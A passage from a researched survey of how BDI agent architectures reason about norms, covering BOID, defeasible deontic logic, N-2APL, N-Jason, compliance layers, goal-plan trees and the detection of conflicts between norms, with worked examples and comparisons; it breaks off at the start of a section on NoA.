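The 2001 paper contains little about planning. By 2002, Dastani and van der Torre were describing BOID as two modules, one that generates goals from the four components and one that turns the goals into sequences of actions. *Programming BOID-plan agents deliberating about conflicts among defeasible mental attitudes and plans* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2004) presents an abstract programming language for both modules. The language has constructs for the agent's attitudes and for its deliberation, in which the agent observes its environment, generates sets of goals, selects among them, and makes and executes plans.

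Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, reconsidered what each component should do with its input. Wanting to go to the dentist and believing that it will hurt doesn't mean wanting the pain, but the original scheme puts the visit and the pain in the same extension. The 2005 proposal lets the belief component include its input in its output but does not require this of the other three, so a believed side effect does not automatically become a desire.

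They also replaced the rule that beliefs always override desires with a more general test of realism. If some of the desires that the agent has acted on are removed, every belief rule that it then applies must be among those it applies with those desires included. A desire may therefore lead to new beliefs, but it can't displace a belief that the agent would otherwise have held. For example, if an agent believes p, desires q, and believes that q would bring about ¬p, it may realistically conclude p and q, but not q and ¬p.

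The researchers noted that some conflicts between beliefs and desires are only apparent. An agent that believes its fence is white and wants it to be green can paint it, because the belief is about the present and the desire is about the future. An agent that wants to keep its car but believes the car will be sold has a real conflict. In their formal examples, the researchers leave out time and treat every such conflict as real.

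By 2020, Broersen was also questioning the order of the modules. He asked why an agent should consider something when resolving conflicts if it has no plan that could make it true. He then asked whether a BOID agent could be ethical, since its moral judgements come from its obligation rules, and so from the programmer who wrote them. Nobody can write a rule for every situation, and he argued that learning the rules from examples would lead to moral relativism. He suggested adding a component for general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance, but offered no design for it.

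Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022), in *BOID\**, made the largest change to the reasoning. In the original, a rule runs from a condition to a conclusion, such as "if a child is drowning, you must help". In BOID\*, obligations and desires run from a purpose to the means, such as "in order to save a life, you must help". Pandžić and colleagues apply this to an agent that is on its way to meet a friend for lunch, as promised, when it sees a drowning child:

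1. The agent applies only its belief and intention rules. It still intends to meet the friend.
2. It then reasons backwards from its purposes. Keeping promises requires meeting the friend, and saving a life requires helping the child.
3. It can't do both. Saving a life has the higher priority, so that line of reasoning prevails.
4. It revises its intentions. It adds "if a child is drowning, help" and reduces the priority of the lunch to zero.

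The original BOID can reach the same decision if the designer ranks the duty to help above the duty to meet the friend. BOID\* makes the reason for this ranking explicit, which would help anyone checking it. But BOID\* still needs a ranking, because the designer has to tell the agent that saving a life matters more than keeping a promise.

Reasoning from purposes also prevents a kind of wishful thinking that putting beliefs first does not prevent. In an example from Thomason, an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if some is available. As an ordinary belief rule, this is "have decaf → decaf available". The original agent adds its desire to the set, applies the belief rule to it and concludes that decaf is available. A BOID\* agent instead forms the intention to have decaf if it is available, and does nothing more until it has reason to believe it is. Pandžić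 and colleagues worked through these cases on paper and discussed implementations only as future work. They also plan to replace numerical priorities with rules stating when obligations matter more than desires.

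## How does defeasible deontic logic derive what an agent should pursue?

An agent that uses defeasible deontic logic settles conflicts by ranking individual rules and tests one conclusion at a time, whereas BOID ranks its four components and returns whole sets of conclusions. Guido Governatori and Antonino Rotolo developed this approach with several colleagues, including two of BOID's designers, Mehdi Dastani and Leendert van der Torre. *Programming Cognitive Agents in Defeasible Logic* (Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, 2005) turned defeasible logic into a programming language for agents with preferences and plans, and illustrated it with an agent that reasons about web services. *Preferences of Agents in Defeasible Logic* (Dastani, Governatori and colleagues, 2005) defined the part that generates goals.

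### Rules, facts and priorities

An agent's theory consists of facts, which nothing can override, and rules. There are three kinds of rule:

- *Strict rules* have conclusions as certain as their premises. A four-year-old passenger is under five.
- *Defeasible rules* allow exceptions. A passenger who came through the ticket barrier has a ticket.
- *Defeaters* can block a conclusion but can't establish one. If the barrier was broken, the agent can no longer infer that the passenger has a ticket, but it can't infer that she lacks one either.

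The theory also includes a superiority relation, a list of rule pairs. The pair r > s means that rule r overrides rule s when their conclusions contradict each other.

Each rule is labelled with an attitude, which can be belief, desire, intention or obligation. A belief rule proves a plain statement about the world, while an obligation rule proves only that something is obligatory. The same theory can therefore yield both "the agent must pay" and "the agent does not pay". Dastani and colleagues call this a violation and distinguish it from a conflict, in which rules support opposite conclusions and the agent may need a priority to choose between them.

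### How a proof works

To prove a conclusion q that does not follow from facts and strict rules alone, the agent goes through these steps:

1. Check that facts and strict rules do not already establish ¬q.
2. Find an applicable rule for q, which is one whose premises the agent has already proved.
3. Find every rule for ¬q. Each one must either have a premise that the agent has refuted, or be weaker than some applicable rule for q.

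The rule that beats an attacker in step 3 can differ from the one found in step 2. Suppose rules r1 and r2 support q, rules s1 and s2 oppose it, and the only priorities are r1 > s1 and r2 > s2. Then r1 beats s1 and r2 beats s2, so the agent proves q even though neither supporting rule beats both opponents. If two opposing rules apply and no priority ranks them, the agent proves neither conclusion.

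Refuting q means showing that every possible proof of q fails. This is weaker than proving ¬q. An agent with no record of a payment can refute "I have paid" without evidence that it did not pay.

### Carrying an attitude through to its consequences

An agent that has the goal of going to Madrid and believes Madrid is in Spain should also have the goal of going to Spain. Rule conversion lets the agent derive this by using a belief rule to reach a conclusion with another attitude, such as a goal or desire, provided that every premise holds with that attitude. *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who usually takes John a box of chocolates when she visits him. If she desires to visit John, the belief rule "visit John ⇒ chocolates" means she also desires to take chocolates.

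A converted rule must have at least one premise. Otherwise, everything the agent believed unconditionally would also become a desire and an obligation. Conversion also fails when some premises are obligations and others are only beliefs. For example, an agent that is obliged to post a parcel and believes the parcel is heavy can't use the rule "post ∧ heavy ⇒ pay extra" to conclude that it is obliged to pay extra.

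Conversion also brings back the dentist problem, in which a patient wants the treatment but not the pain. Governatori and colleagues point out that a stronger rule can stop an unwanted side effect from becoming an intention. In the dentist's case, however, they accept the result because, in their view, the patient does intend some pain as a means to an end.

The 2005 version also permits conversions between other attitudes. If obligation rules convert to intentions, an agent that intends the premise of such a rule also intends what the rule prescribes. Dastani and colleagues compare this to regimentation.

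### Chaining an obligation to its reparations

Contrary-to-duty obligations usually need a rule each. The chain operator, written ⊗ or ⊙, puts an obligation and its reparations into a single rule:

drive car ⇒OBL ¬damage ⊗ compensate ⊗ foreclosure

A driver must not cause damage. One who does must pay compensation, and one who fails to pay faces foreclosure. The operator ⊗ expresses this kind of chain, so the rule a ⇒ b ⊗ c combines two rules, a ⇒ b and a ∧ ¬b ⇒ c.

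In both versions, the agent moves to the next obligation in the chain if it can refute that it met the earlier one. An obligation can therefore count as unmet before the agent has had time to meet it. Under the rule "order ⇒OBL pay ⊗ pay interest", an agent that has just placed an order has no proof of payment, so it already owes interest. Dastani and colleagues handle deadlines by writing them into the propositions, so that "pay $600 within one day" is a single indivisible statement. *Rule-based agents in temporalised defeasible logic* (Governatori, Padmanabhan and Rotolo, 2006) extended the approach to rules that refer to time.

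### An obligation defeats an intention

The main example in the 2005 paper is an agent that wants an application server and can order one from supplier X or supplier Y. The agent uses Linux, and will have $700 in four days. Supplier Y charges $600 if the agent pays within a day and $660 otherwise. Five of the original seven rules are enough to show the reasoning:

- b1: $700 in four days ⇒BEL ¬pay $600 within a day
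- i1: want server ⇒INT order from X ⊗ order from Y
- i2: Linux ⇒INT ¬order from X
- i3: intend to order from Y ⇒INT ¬pay $660
- o1: intend to order from Y ⇒OBL pay $600 within a day ⊗ pay $660
- Priorities: i2 > i1 and o1 > i3. Beliefs override everything else.

The agent reasons as follows:

1. By b1, it believes that it won't pay $600 within a day.
2. Rules i1 and i2 disagree about supplier X. Since i2 is stronger, the agent intends not to order from X.
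3. It moves to the second choice in i1 and intends to order from Y.
4. This intention makes i3 and o1 applicable. The agent won't pay the $600, so o1 now calls for $660, while i3 opposes paying it.
5. Because o1 > i3, the agent is obliged to pay $660.
6. If obligations convert to intentions, it also intends to pay.

If i3 > o1 replaces o1 > i3, the first four steps stay the same, but at step 5 the agent concludes that it intends not to pay $660, and it can't prove the obligation. With no priority between the two rules, the agent should reach neither conclusion under the printed proof conditions, although Dastani and colleagues list the intention not to pay among the results.

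With the priority reversed, the agent concludes that it has no obligation to Y, so it has not decided to break one. Supplier Y would still expect $660. Dastani and colleagues call such an agent "strongly deviant". They also describe a "strongly independent" agent, which concludes both that it must pay and that it intends not to. Of the two, only the independent agent can knowingly violate a norm.

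### Four attitudes from one list of preferences

The 2015 version avoids this problem by never letting an intention defeat an obligation. Governatori and colleagues also replace the separate rules for desires and intentions with outcome rules, which list acceptable options from best to worst. Alice's rule for Saturday is to visit John, or else visit her parents, or else watch a film at home. The agent derives four attitudes from this list. The last is a "social intention", which violates no norm. The table shows the results when John is away, and when he is at home but under a form of house arrest that forbids visitors.

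| Attitude | What Alice takes from the list | John is away | Visits are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire | Every option that no stronger rule opposes | All three | All three |
| Goal | The best of these | John | John |
| Intention | The best option that her beliefs allow | Parents | John |
| Social intention | The best option that her beliefs and obligations allow | Parents | Parents |

When visits are forbidden, the logic yields both an intention to visit John and a social intention to visit her parents, but does not determine which one the agent should follow. Governatori and colleagues leave the decision to comply to the agent or its designer, so the logic shows what compliance would require but not whether it is worthwhile.

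The new definition also fixes a problem with second choices. Under the 2005 conditions, an agent may adopt its second choice as long as it doesn't believe that the first has already come about, so without rule i2 the buyer would intend to order from both suppliers. In the 2015 version, the buyer needs a belief or obligation that rules out the first choice before it can adopt the second.

### How fast the agent can reason

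Governatori and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find every conclusion of a theory in time proportional to the theory's size, so a theory twice as large would take about twice as long. They define size as the number of rules plus the number of times that basic statements occur in the facts and rules. Most competing frameworks, they say, typically need exponential time.

The algorithm shrinks the theory as it proves statements. It deletes each proved statement from the premises of other rules, discards rules that can no longer apply, and shortens the chains. When a rule has no premises left, the algorithm compares it with opposing rules and may prove its conclusion. It stops when a pass over the rules adds nothing new.

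The proof assumes a finite theory without variables, so a designer who wants the rule "any agent that borrows an item from another must return it" has to write a copy for every combination of borrower, lender and item. With 100 agents and 50 items, that is nearly 500,000 copies. The time is still proportional to the size of the theory, but the theory is now much larger. The definition of size also leaves out the priorities between rules, and a theory with n rules can have up to n(n − 1)/2 priorities.

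Another drawback of the logic's speed is that it can allow intentions that are each harmless but together break a norm. Suppose an agent wants to drink at a party and drive home, an obligation forbids drunk driving, and the agent has the belief rule "drink ∧ drive ⇒ drunk driving". Under the 2015 proof conditions, drinking and driving are each social intentions because no rule opposes either one. The obligation blocks only the conclusion "drunk driving". The agent therefore has social intentions to drink and to drive but none to drive drunk, even though it believes that the first two amount to the third. As in BOID, rules run only forwards, so the agent cannot reason from the forbidden result back to its causes.

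To avoid the violation, the agent would have to give up drinking or driving. An agent with dozens of intentions might have to search through many combinations of them. Governatori and Rotolo (2007), in *BIO Logical Agents*, had already concluded that a social agent, one whose obligations prevail over its intentions, either needs more complex computations or has philosophical drawbacks. Rotolo's later *Norm Compliance of Rule-Based Cognitive Agents* seeks compliance by using belief revision techniques to change the agent's rules and make it reconsider its intentions.

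### Finer priorities than BOID's

Ranking individual rules solves the taxi problem, which BOID's agent types could not solve, because the designer can rank the speed limit below a medical emergency but above arriving early. Governatori and colleagues consider their framework significantly richer than BOID, which they say has only simple criteria for handling conflicts between rule types. A designer can still state a general policy, such as "obligations override social intentions", and add priorities between particular rules where needed.

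BOID has an advantage over defeasible logic when the designer has not ranked the conflicting rules. Al promised incompatible tasks to Bob and Chris, and BOID gives him two courses of action to compare. Defeasible logic gives him no obligation either way if he treats the promise to Chris as a reason against doing Bob's task and neither promise outranks the other. This caution makes sense for beliefs, since an agent with equally good evidence on both sides should not pick one. It is less helpful for action, because Al will let somebody down even if he does nothing. Governatori and colleagues relax this caution for desires, so an agent can have opposite desires, but keep it for goals and intentions.

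### What the rules leave out

Someone has to set every priority by hand, and the priorities don't take amounts into account. If o1 beats i3, it does so whether the agent owes $660 or $660,000. The agent also can't consider that a fine is unlikely, because the rules contain no probabilities.

Dastani and colleagues count violations as a partial substitute for costs. A designer can forbid the agent to derive any goal that requires more than n violations along a chain. With n = 0, the buyer could not derive the obligation to pay $660, because that obligation arises only after it has missed the $600 payment. The count still gives a late payment and a car crash equal weight.

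Writing the rules correctly is also difficult, as Governatori and colleagues acknowledge and one of their own examples shows. A maker of spectacles uses a laser to shape lenses, and a new regulation forbids lasers unless staff wear protective goggles. They formalise the regulation as the chain "¬laser ⊗ goggles". Under this chain, a factory that uses the laser with goggles violates the ban but is compliant because it makes up for the violation. On an ordinary reading of the regulation, that factory has violated nothing. An exception to the ban would express the regulation better than a reparation, and the difference would matter to an agent that records its violations.

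They reply that the effort is worthwhile because the resulting theory is quick to compute and many organisations already describe complex systems with rules. Such systems may contain thousands of rules. They argue that handling exceptions through priorities drastically reduces that number. They cite several implementations of the logic, including a reasoner called SPINdle, and say that these can handle very large knowledge bases. Their own paper has proofs and small examples but no timings.

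Several of the same researchers have also tried to make the language more expressive. In *Contextual deliberation of cognitive agents in defeasible logic*, Dastani, Governatori and colleagues added preferences among rules and nested rules, whose conclusions are themselves rules. An agent could then, in a certain context, prefer its rule for travelling by train to its rule for flying, or replace one with the other. They argue that this gives the language just the right expressive power for a wide class of interactions between attitudes. The designer can specify when a priority applies, but still has to write the priority. More recently, *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) connected this kind of reasoning with formal argumentation, and researchers have also used the logic to supervise agents that learn by trial and error.

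## How is norm reasoning built into BDI programming languages?

BOID and defeasible deontic logic are used to determine which goals an agent should pursue. A running agent also has to pick plans from its library, fit them into the time it has and carry them out, and BDI programming languages handle this part. Well-known examples are AgentSpeak(L), its extension Jason, and 2APL. In any of these, a programmer who knows the norms in advance can write a plan that responds to a particular obligation. But Alechina and colleagues observed in 2012 that such languages typically had no support for weighing an agent's goals against norms, sanctions and deadlines. Designers have tried to add this support by changing the language's interpreter, putting a separate layer on top of the agent, or writing norms as ordinary goals and plans.

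### Obligations add goals, prohibitions suppress plans

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck described an early method in *Norm-based behaviour modification in BDI agents* (2009). When an agent accepts an obligation, it acquires a new goal and selects a plan for it. When it accepts a prohibition, it suppresses the plans that would violate the prohibition. For example, if a city banned private cars from its centre, the commuter would suppress its driving plan and choose among the other three. Meneguzzi and Luck implemented the method by giving an AgentSpeak(L) agent extra plans and the ability to reason about its own plan library.

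The agent can adapt to a norm while running, so the programmer does not have to foresee every norm. However, as Winikoff and colleagues note, it cannot violate a norm intentionally. Once the commuter had accepted the car ban, it could not drive an injured neighbour to hospital. The method also assumes that accepted norms do not conflict, and Alechina and colleagues point out that it ignores sanctions and does not consider whether the agent's plans fit its deadlines. Later, in *BDI reasoning with normative considerations* (2015), Meneguzzi, Rodrigues, Luck and colleagues proposed ν-BDI, a design that chooses plans by their utility, and argued that earlier norm-aware designs had limited agents more than the norms required.

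### N-2APL turns obligations into goals with deadlines

N-2APL, which Alechina and colleagues built on 2APL, lets an agent violate a norm when it has something more important to do. When an obligation's condition is met, the agent adds the obligation and its deadline to its goals, with a priority that matches the importance of avoiding the sanction. For example, an agent that places no value on reviewing papers may still return a review to stay off a blacklist.

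The programmer ranks all goals and sanctions together. Ranking every sanction above every goal produces a social agent, and the reverse produces a selfish one, as in BOID. The programmer can also mix goals and sanctions, for example by ranking a family emergency above a review and the review above tidying the office.

The agent keeps prohibitions in a separate list. A plan violates a prohibition if one of its actions in the outside world would bring about the forbidden state. The agent drops such a plan if avoiding the sanction matters more than the plan's goal, but keeps it if the two matter equally.

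Each plan comes with an estimate of how long it takes. The programmer marks some plans as atomic, meaning the agent can carry out only one of them at a time. Reviewing a paper might be atomic because it needs the agent's full attention, so the agent can't review two papers at once. Eating lunch and taking a train are not atomic, so the agent can do both while it reviews.

The scheduler then decides which plans to keep:

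1. It takes the plans in order of priority, starting with the highest.
2. It keeps a non-atomic plan if the agent can start it now and finish by the deadline.
3. It inserts an atomic plan among the atomic plans it has already kept, with the earliest deadline first. The new plan stays only if every plan in the sequence still finishes on time.
4. It drops any plan, atomic or not, that violates a prohibition of higher priority than the plan.

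Suppose an agent has a family emergency and two reviews to write. Review A is for a major conference and review B is for a workshop, so missing A carries the worse sanction. The plans for all three tasks are atomic.

| Plan, in order of priority | Time needed | Due at | Finishing time if added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 3 h | 4 h | 3 h | Kept |
| Review A | 2 h | 4.5 h | 5 h | Dropped |
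| Review B | 2 h | 8 h | 5 h | Kept |

The agent deals with the emergency, then writes review B and accepts the sanction for missing A. It writes B, the less important review, because it can finish only B in time. If the emergency took two and a half hours, the agent could finish A at 4.5 hours and B at 6.5, and would violate no norms. If A ranked above the emergency, the agent would write A and drop the emergency.

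The result should be the same if B ranks above A. But in that case the printed algorithm delays B by two hours to make room for A, then does not move B back when it finds that A doesn't fit. A programmer who implements it would need to restore B's original start time.

An agent also can't pause an atomic plan and continue it later. Suppose it has spent half an hour on B when the emergency arises. The scheduler treats a plan in progress as continuing at once, so it adds the remaining hour and a half to the emergency's three hours. Work on the emergency would then finish half an hour late, so the scheduler drops B. The obligation is still among the agent's goals, so the agent can adopt the plan again, but it has to start the review from the beginning.

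When a plan can't meet its deadline, an N-2APL agent drops it completely, because it treats the sanction as certain and late work as worthless. This suits a baker who can't finish a wedding cake in time, but not a customer with an unpaid bill, where paying late is still worthwhile. The agent would pay late only if the organisation sent it a new obligation to do so.

### The price of a fast decision

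N-2APL does not always find the best schedule. Suppose an agent has one review that takes four hours and two that take two hours each. All three are due in four hours and have the same priority. The best schedule contains the two short reviews, but if the scheduler considers the long one first, it keeps that one and drops the two short ones.

Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the best schedule is an NP-complete problem. Under the standard assumption that NP-complete problems have no tractable procedure, an agent can't always find the best schedule in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of plans. If all the plans have the same deadline, the problem becomes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag.

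They therefore settle for a "preference-maximal" set of plans. All the plans in such a set meet their deadlines, and the agent has one of three reasons for leaving out any other plan:

- The plan could not meet its deadline even by itself.
- It clashes with plans of the same or higher priority that the agent has kept.
- It violates a prohibition of the same or higher priority.

The N-2APL scheduler always finds such a set, in time proportional to the square of the number of plans, so doubling the plans roughly quadruples the time.

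This guarantee depends on several restrictions, and Alechina and colleagues prove that relaxing any of the following would lose it:

- *Prohibitions have no deadlines.* If a ban on telephone calls ended at 5 p.m., the scheduler would have to consider delaying a call until then, and this turns scheduling into another problem with no known fast solution.
- *Atomic plans can't be parts of larger plans.* Otherwise the scheduler would have to fit each atomic part in after the steps that precede it.
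- *Atomic plans can run alongside non-atomic ones.* In 2APL and Jason, an atomic plan normally stops everything else.
- *Actions in the outside world can run in parallel.* If they had to take turns, the duration of each plan would depend on what else the agent was doing.

The agent must also know in advance how long each plan takes, and a higher priority must outweigh any number of lower ones. The second condition is more troubling for an agent that weighs sanctions. If being late for a major conference is worse than being late for a workshop, the agent will miss ten workshop deadlines to meet the conference's. Alechina and colleagues defend ranking sanctions without measuring them, because it may be impossible to say whether one blacklisting equals two lesser ones. But an agent that could add up sanctions would face the knapsack problem again. The ranking also does not account for the chance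 that a sanction is never applied. The case for N-2APL consists of definitions and proofs, without experiments.

### Norms that arrive without a plan

An N-2APL agent can only fulfil an obligation if one of its plans serves the new goal. In *N-Jason*, Lee, Padget and colleagues (2014) looked at agents that encounter a norm their programmer did not know about. A conventional agent has no plan that the norm triggers, so it ignores the norm and may be punished for not doing something it could easily have done. They also objected to the usual way of handling known norms, in which the programmer gives norm-following plans priority over all others. This turns the norms into hard constraints that the agent can't violate.

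N-Jason extends Jason's interpreter so that the agent looks inside an unfamiliar obligation for something it can already do. For example, an agent might receive an obligation to be at position (3, 4) by time 900, with priority 10. It has no plan for obligations of this kind, but it does have a plan for moving to any given position, which takes 50 units of time. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts the required event, "be at (3, 4)", from the obligation.
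2. It searches its library for plans relevant to that event. If it finds one, it treats the obligation as a new goal.
3. It checks which of these plans it can use in the current situation, and selects one.
4. It schedules the plan by priority and deadline, much as in N-2APL. To finish on time, it must start moving by time 850.

N-Jason's scheduler compares the intention itself with the forbidden event, whereas N-2APL checks everything the plan would bring about. An N-Jason agent could therefore miss a violation that is only a side effect of a plan. N-Jason also drops a forbidden plan if its priority is equal to or lower than the prohibition's.

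In a shorter paper on the same system, *Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (2014), Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting behaviour may surprise the programmer, who never connected the plan with the norm. This approach also needs the norm and the plan library to use the same vocabulary. An obligation to "report to the north gate" would match nothing in the example above, even if the gate is at (3, 4). N-Jason handles norms that name events or actions, and the researchers left norms about states to future work. They also wanted the agent to notice when its scheduler drops an obligation, so it could tell whoever enforces the norm to expect a violation.

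JaCaMo leaves more to the programmer. It combines Jason with CArtAgO, which programs the agents' shared environment, and Moise, which describes their organisation. When the organisation creates an obligation, the agent receives an event announcing it. Winikoff and colleagues note that JaCaMo has no further mechanism for reasoning about norms, so the programmer has to write the plans that respond to the event, including any decision to ignore it. Alechina and colleagues believed that N-2APL agents could also work within JaCaMo, which would combine JaCaMo's organisations with N-2APL's scheduler.

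### A separate layer that enforces compliance

N-2APL and N-Jason each depend on the internals of one language. Van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues (2013), in *Agent Reasoning for Norm Compliance*, instead defined a layer that works on top of any mechanism for choosing actions. Once the agent has decided to follow a set of norms, the layer blocks actions that the norms forbid and inserts actions that they require, even if the agent would not have chosen them.

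Their example is a rescue robot that searches a building room by room. In one deployment it works with other robots, under a norm that it must tell them it has searched a room before it goes to another. The norm applies only to this team, so the designers don't want to build it into the robot permanently. Giving the robot a goal of informing the others would not be enough, because it might pursue the goal after leaving the room.

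The layer stores the norm as rules about the current and next steps. When the robot has searched the room, the rules forbid it to leave and set a marker meaning "waiting". While the marker is set, the robot may do anything except leave, and the layer may insert the message. Once the robot has sent the message, the marker disappears and the robot may leave. The rules use only part of linear temporal logic, which Panagiotidi used for tracking norms. They can require or forbid actions but not states, and they can't require something to happen "eventually".

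Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that every step the robot takes complies with its norms. They call this weak compliance, because the robot stops if it has no compliant action left. The timing of the required actions also matters. A "greedy" layer inserts them as early as possible, which can lead the robot into a state where the norms forbid everything it wants to do. A "lazy" layer delays them until the last moment, which can leave the robot with two required actions at once. The researchers found examples in which each strategy fails even though a compliant course of action exists.

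Stopping may itself violate a norm. In *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (2015), van Riemsdijk and colleagues describe a robot in a care facility. The family requires it to leave the patient's room as soon as they arrive, and the doctor requires it to hold a device as soon as she asks. If the family arrives just as the doctor asks, the robot can't do both. Under the earlier definition, it complies by stopping, but the family and the doctor would both say it has broken their rule.

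The 2015 framework therefore defines strong compliance, which requires every step of an unending run to satisfy the norms. The agent may not stop, but it may wait, because waiting can be a legitimate way to avoid a forbidden action. As the care robot example shows, no mechanism can guarantee strong compliance with every set of norms. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that an agent strongly complies exactly when it never reaches a state in which the norms require an impossible action, require two actions at once, or both require and forbid the same action.

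They also identify some sets of norms with which any agent can strongly comply:

- Norms that only forbid actions. The agent can always wait.
- Norms that require an action immediately, if the agent can always perform the action when a norm requires it and no two of these norms ever apply together.
- Norms that require one action before another, like the rescue team's. An agent may comply with these by waiting forever, so the robot could obey its norm by never leaving the first room.

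These guarantees could help a designer check a set of norms before giving it to an agent. The layer can't resolve the care robot's problem, because someone has to decide whether the family's rule or the doctor's should give way. The researchers left reasoning about violations to future work.

### Norms as ordinary goals and plans

All of these designs need an extended language or additional software to run the agent. In 2026, Winikoff and colleagues proposed a method that works in unmodified Jason and, with small changes, in other BDI languages. It turns each norm into a goal-plan tree, a standard way of drawing a BDI program. The tree shows the alternative plans for achieving each goal and the steps in each plan.

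The ticket norm becomes a goal with three plans:

- *Violate.* If the agent is a paying passenger, do nothing.
- *Conform.* If the agent is a paying passenger, buy a ticket.
- *Not applicable.* If the agent is not a paying passenger, do nothing.

The first and third plans contain the same steps, but an agent that chooses "violate" takes the likely fine into account. The programmer then links this tree to the plan for public transport, at a point where the agent can still buy a ticket. The link can go at the start of the plan if passengers can buy tickets online, but it has to come after the agent reaches the station if the only ticket machine is there.

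Programmers handle a norm that forbids an action in a similar way. If passengers must not make telephone calls, the programmer replaces every call in the agent's plans with a link to the norm's tree. The call moves into the "violate" plan, so the agent can't make one without first considering the norm.

The programmer also labels each plan with "valuings", which are properties that count for or against it, such as "fast", "sustainable" or a cost. The agent has preferences over these valuings and chooses a plan that no other available plan beats. The preferences don't have to rank every pair of options or reduce them to one number, but they must not be circular. The valuings of the norm's plans carry over to the public transport plan, so the agent considers the fare and the fine before it decides how to travel.

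### Buying a ticket, riding without one or driving

In the commuter example, the agent prefers faster options, and chooses the cheaper of two equally fast ones. If it values sustainability, it counts a sustainable option as one step faster, which puts public transport level with driving and ride-sharing. Winikoff and colleagues set the cost of a ticket at 1, the anticipated fine at 1.5, driving at 2 and ride-sharing at 3. The anticipated fine allows for the chance of escaping inspection, but they do not calculate it by multiplying the probability of a fine by its amount, because people tend not to reason that way.

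The agent multiplies the ticket's cost by a factor that expresses its attitude to public services. A factor below 1 means that it is glad to support them. An agent that values sustainability, has no car and lives too far away to walk makes these comparisons:

| Factor | Adjusted cost of ticket | Anticipated fine | Ride-sharing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Buy a ticket |
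| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | Ride without a ticket |

With these costs, the agent's choice changes when the factor exceeds 1.5. The valuings of the "violate" plan also include a loss of reputation, but the example's preferences compare only speed, sustainability and cost, so reputation doesn't affect the choice.

The norm can also change how the agent travels. Suppose it has a car, its factor is 1 and driving costs only 0.8. Without the norm, it would take the train, which appears to be free, but with the norm the train costs at least 1, so the agent drives. If it does not value sustainability, it takes the fastest option available, by car or ride-sharing, and the ticket norm never applies.

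Winikoff and colleagues then changed the example to see how much code would need rewriting. They added a norm for passengers with reduced fares, who must carry a card to prove their entitlement. This norm has two "violate" plans, because a passenger can travel without any ticket or with a reduced ticket but no card. They had to add a tree for the new norm, adjust a link and narrow the definition of a paying passenger, but the rest of the program stayed the same.

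They also let the agent work from home, under norms that limit home working to three days a week and favour attending certain meetings in person. In one case the agent sets out for the office to comply, but the journey fails and it is running late for a meeting. It then works from home, knowingly violating the norm, because being on time matters more. The agent reconsiders compliance through the language's usual procedure for trying another plan after one fails.

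### How the designs compare

Winikoff and colleagues compared their method with earlier work on four abilities. The table gives their own assessment, and they chose the criteria.

| Design | Adds steps to comply | Can violate knowingly | Considers norms when selecting plans | Works with an unmodified BDI language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck | No | No | Qualified | No |
| N-2APL | No | Yes | No | No |
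| N-Jason | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| NBDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| ν-BDI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| JaCaMo | No | Yes | No | No |
| Social commitments | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Goal-plan trees (2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

NBDI, an architecture by dos Santos Neto and others, is different from n-BDI, a design by Criado and colleagues that the table leaves out. Social commitments are promises between agents and usually include no information about sanctions.

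Some of the table's entries are debatable. Meneguzzi and Luck's agent and the N-2APL agent both adopt new goals to meet obligations, so they take extra steps to comply. The "no" makes sense only if "adding steps" means inserting them at the right point in an existing plan, as when the commuter buys a ticket before boarding. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues' layer can insert an action like this, but it is not in the table. N-2APL also rejects plans that violate important prohibitions, so it considers norms to a limited extent when selecting plans.

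The four criteria also leave out the handling of time, which is N-2APL's main strength. The goal-plan method has no scheduler, so it doesn't help an agent decide which obligations it can meet when several fall due on the same afternoon. The method suits an agent that has a few known norms and can choose between ways of reaching its goal.

Winikoff and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has difficulty with norms that forbid a state, such as being on a train without a ticket. The agent would have to foresee which plans lead to that state, and BDI languages do not normally look ahead. The researchers suggest forbidding the action that leads to the state instead, in this case boarding without a ticket. This often works, but a passenger who boards with a ticket and then loses it has broken the original norm but not the substitute.

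The programmer also has to write each norm's tree and find the places to link it before the agent runs. Adding a norm later would mean adding plans to a running agent, which the method does not yet support, so N-Jason is better suited to unfamiliar norms. Winikoff and colleagues have published working code for the commuter, but they have not built a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent. For a larger test, they suggest a simulation of the COVID-19 crisis. Its agents can already follow or violate norms in a rudimentary way, but programmers have to redesign the simulation for each new norm.

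## What does an agent do when two norms conflict?

A programmer who knows all of an agent's norms in advance can check that they are compatible, or rank them, as N-2APL requires. In an open system, an agent collects norms from several sources, such as an employer, a client and the owner of a service it uses, and each may be unaware of the others' rules. *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, a 2017 survey by Santos, Zahn and colleagues, defines a normative conflict as a situation in which fulfilling one norm violates another.

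### Direct and indirect conflicts

In a direct conflict, one norm requires an agent to do something that another norm forbids it to do at the same time. For example, a hospital robot may be both required and forbidden to enter ward 6. The robot can detect this conflict by comparing the two norms.

In an indirect conflict, the norms mention different acts or states, so the agent also needs to know how these are related. There are several ways this can happen:

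- *The acts exclude each other.* The robot must be at the north entrance at noon and at the south entrance at noon.
- *One act is part of another.* A rescue team must evacuate people by helicopter, but a safety rule forbids flying in bad weather.
- *A plan has a forbidden side effect.* An agent must analyse some data, but the service it would use publishes all the data it receives, and a contract forbids this.

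A permission can also clash with a prohibition, but the agent can avoid a violation by not doing what is permitted. Some researchers therefore call this clash an "inconsistency" and use "conflict" only for an obligation that clashes with a prohibition. According to Santos and colleagues, a 2007 paper on the NoA architecture reverses the two terms.

Conflicts between norms differ from the conflicts between obligations and desires that BOID handles. An agent that wants to smoke in a non-smoking office can comply by giving up that desire. But when two obligations exclude each other, the agent will violate at least one of them whatever it does.

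### How NoA checks its plans

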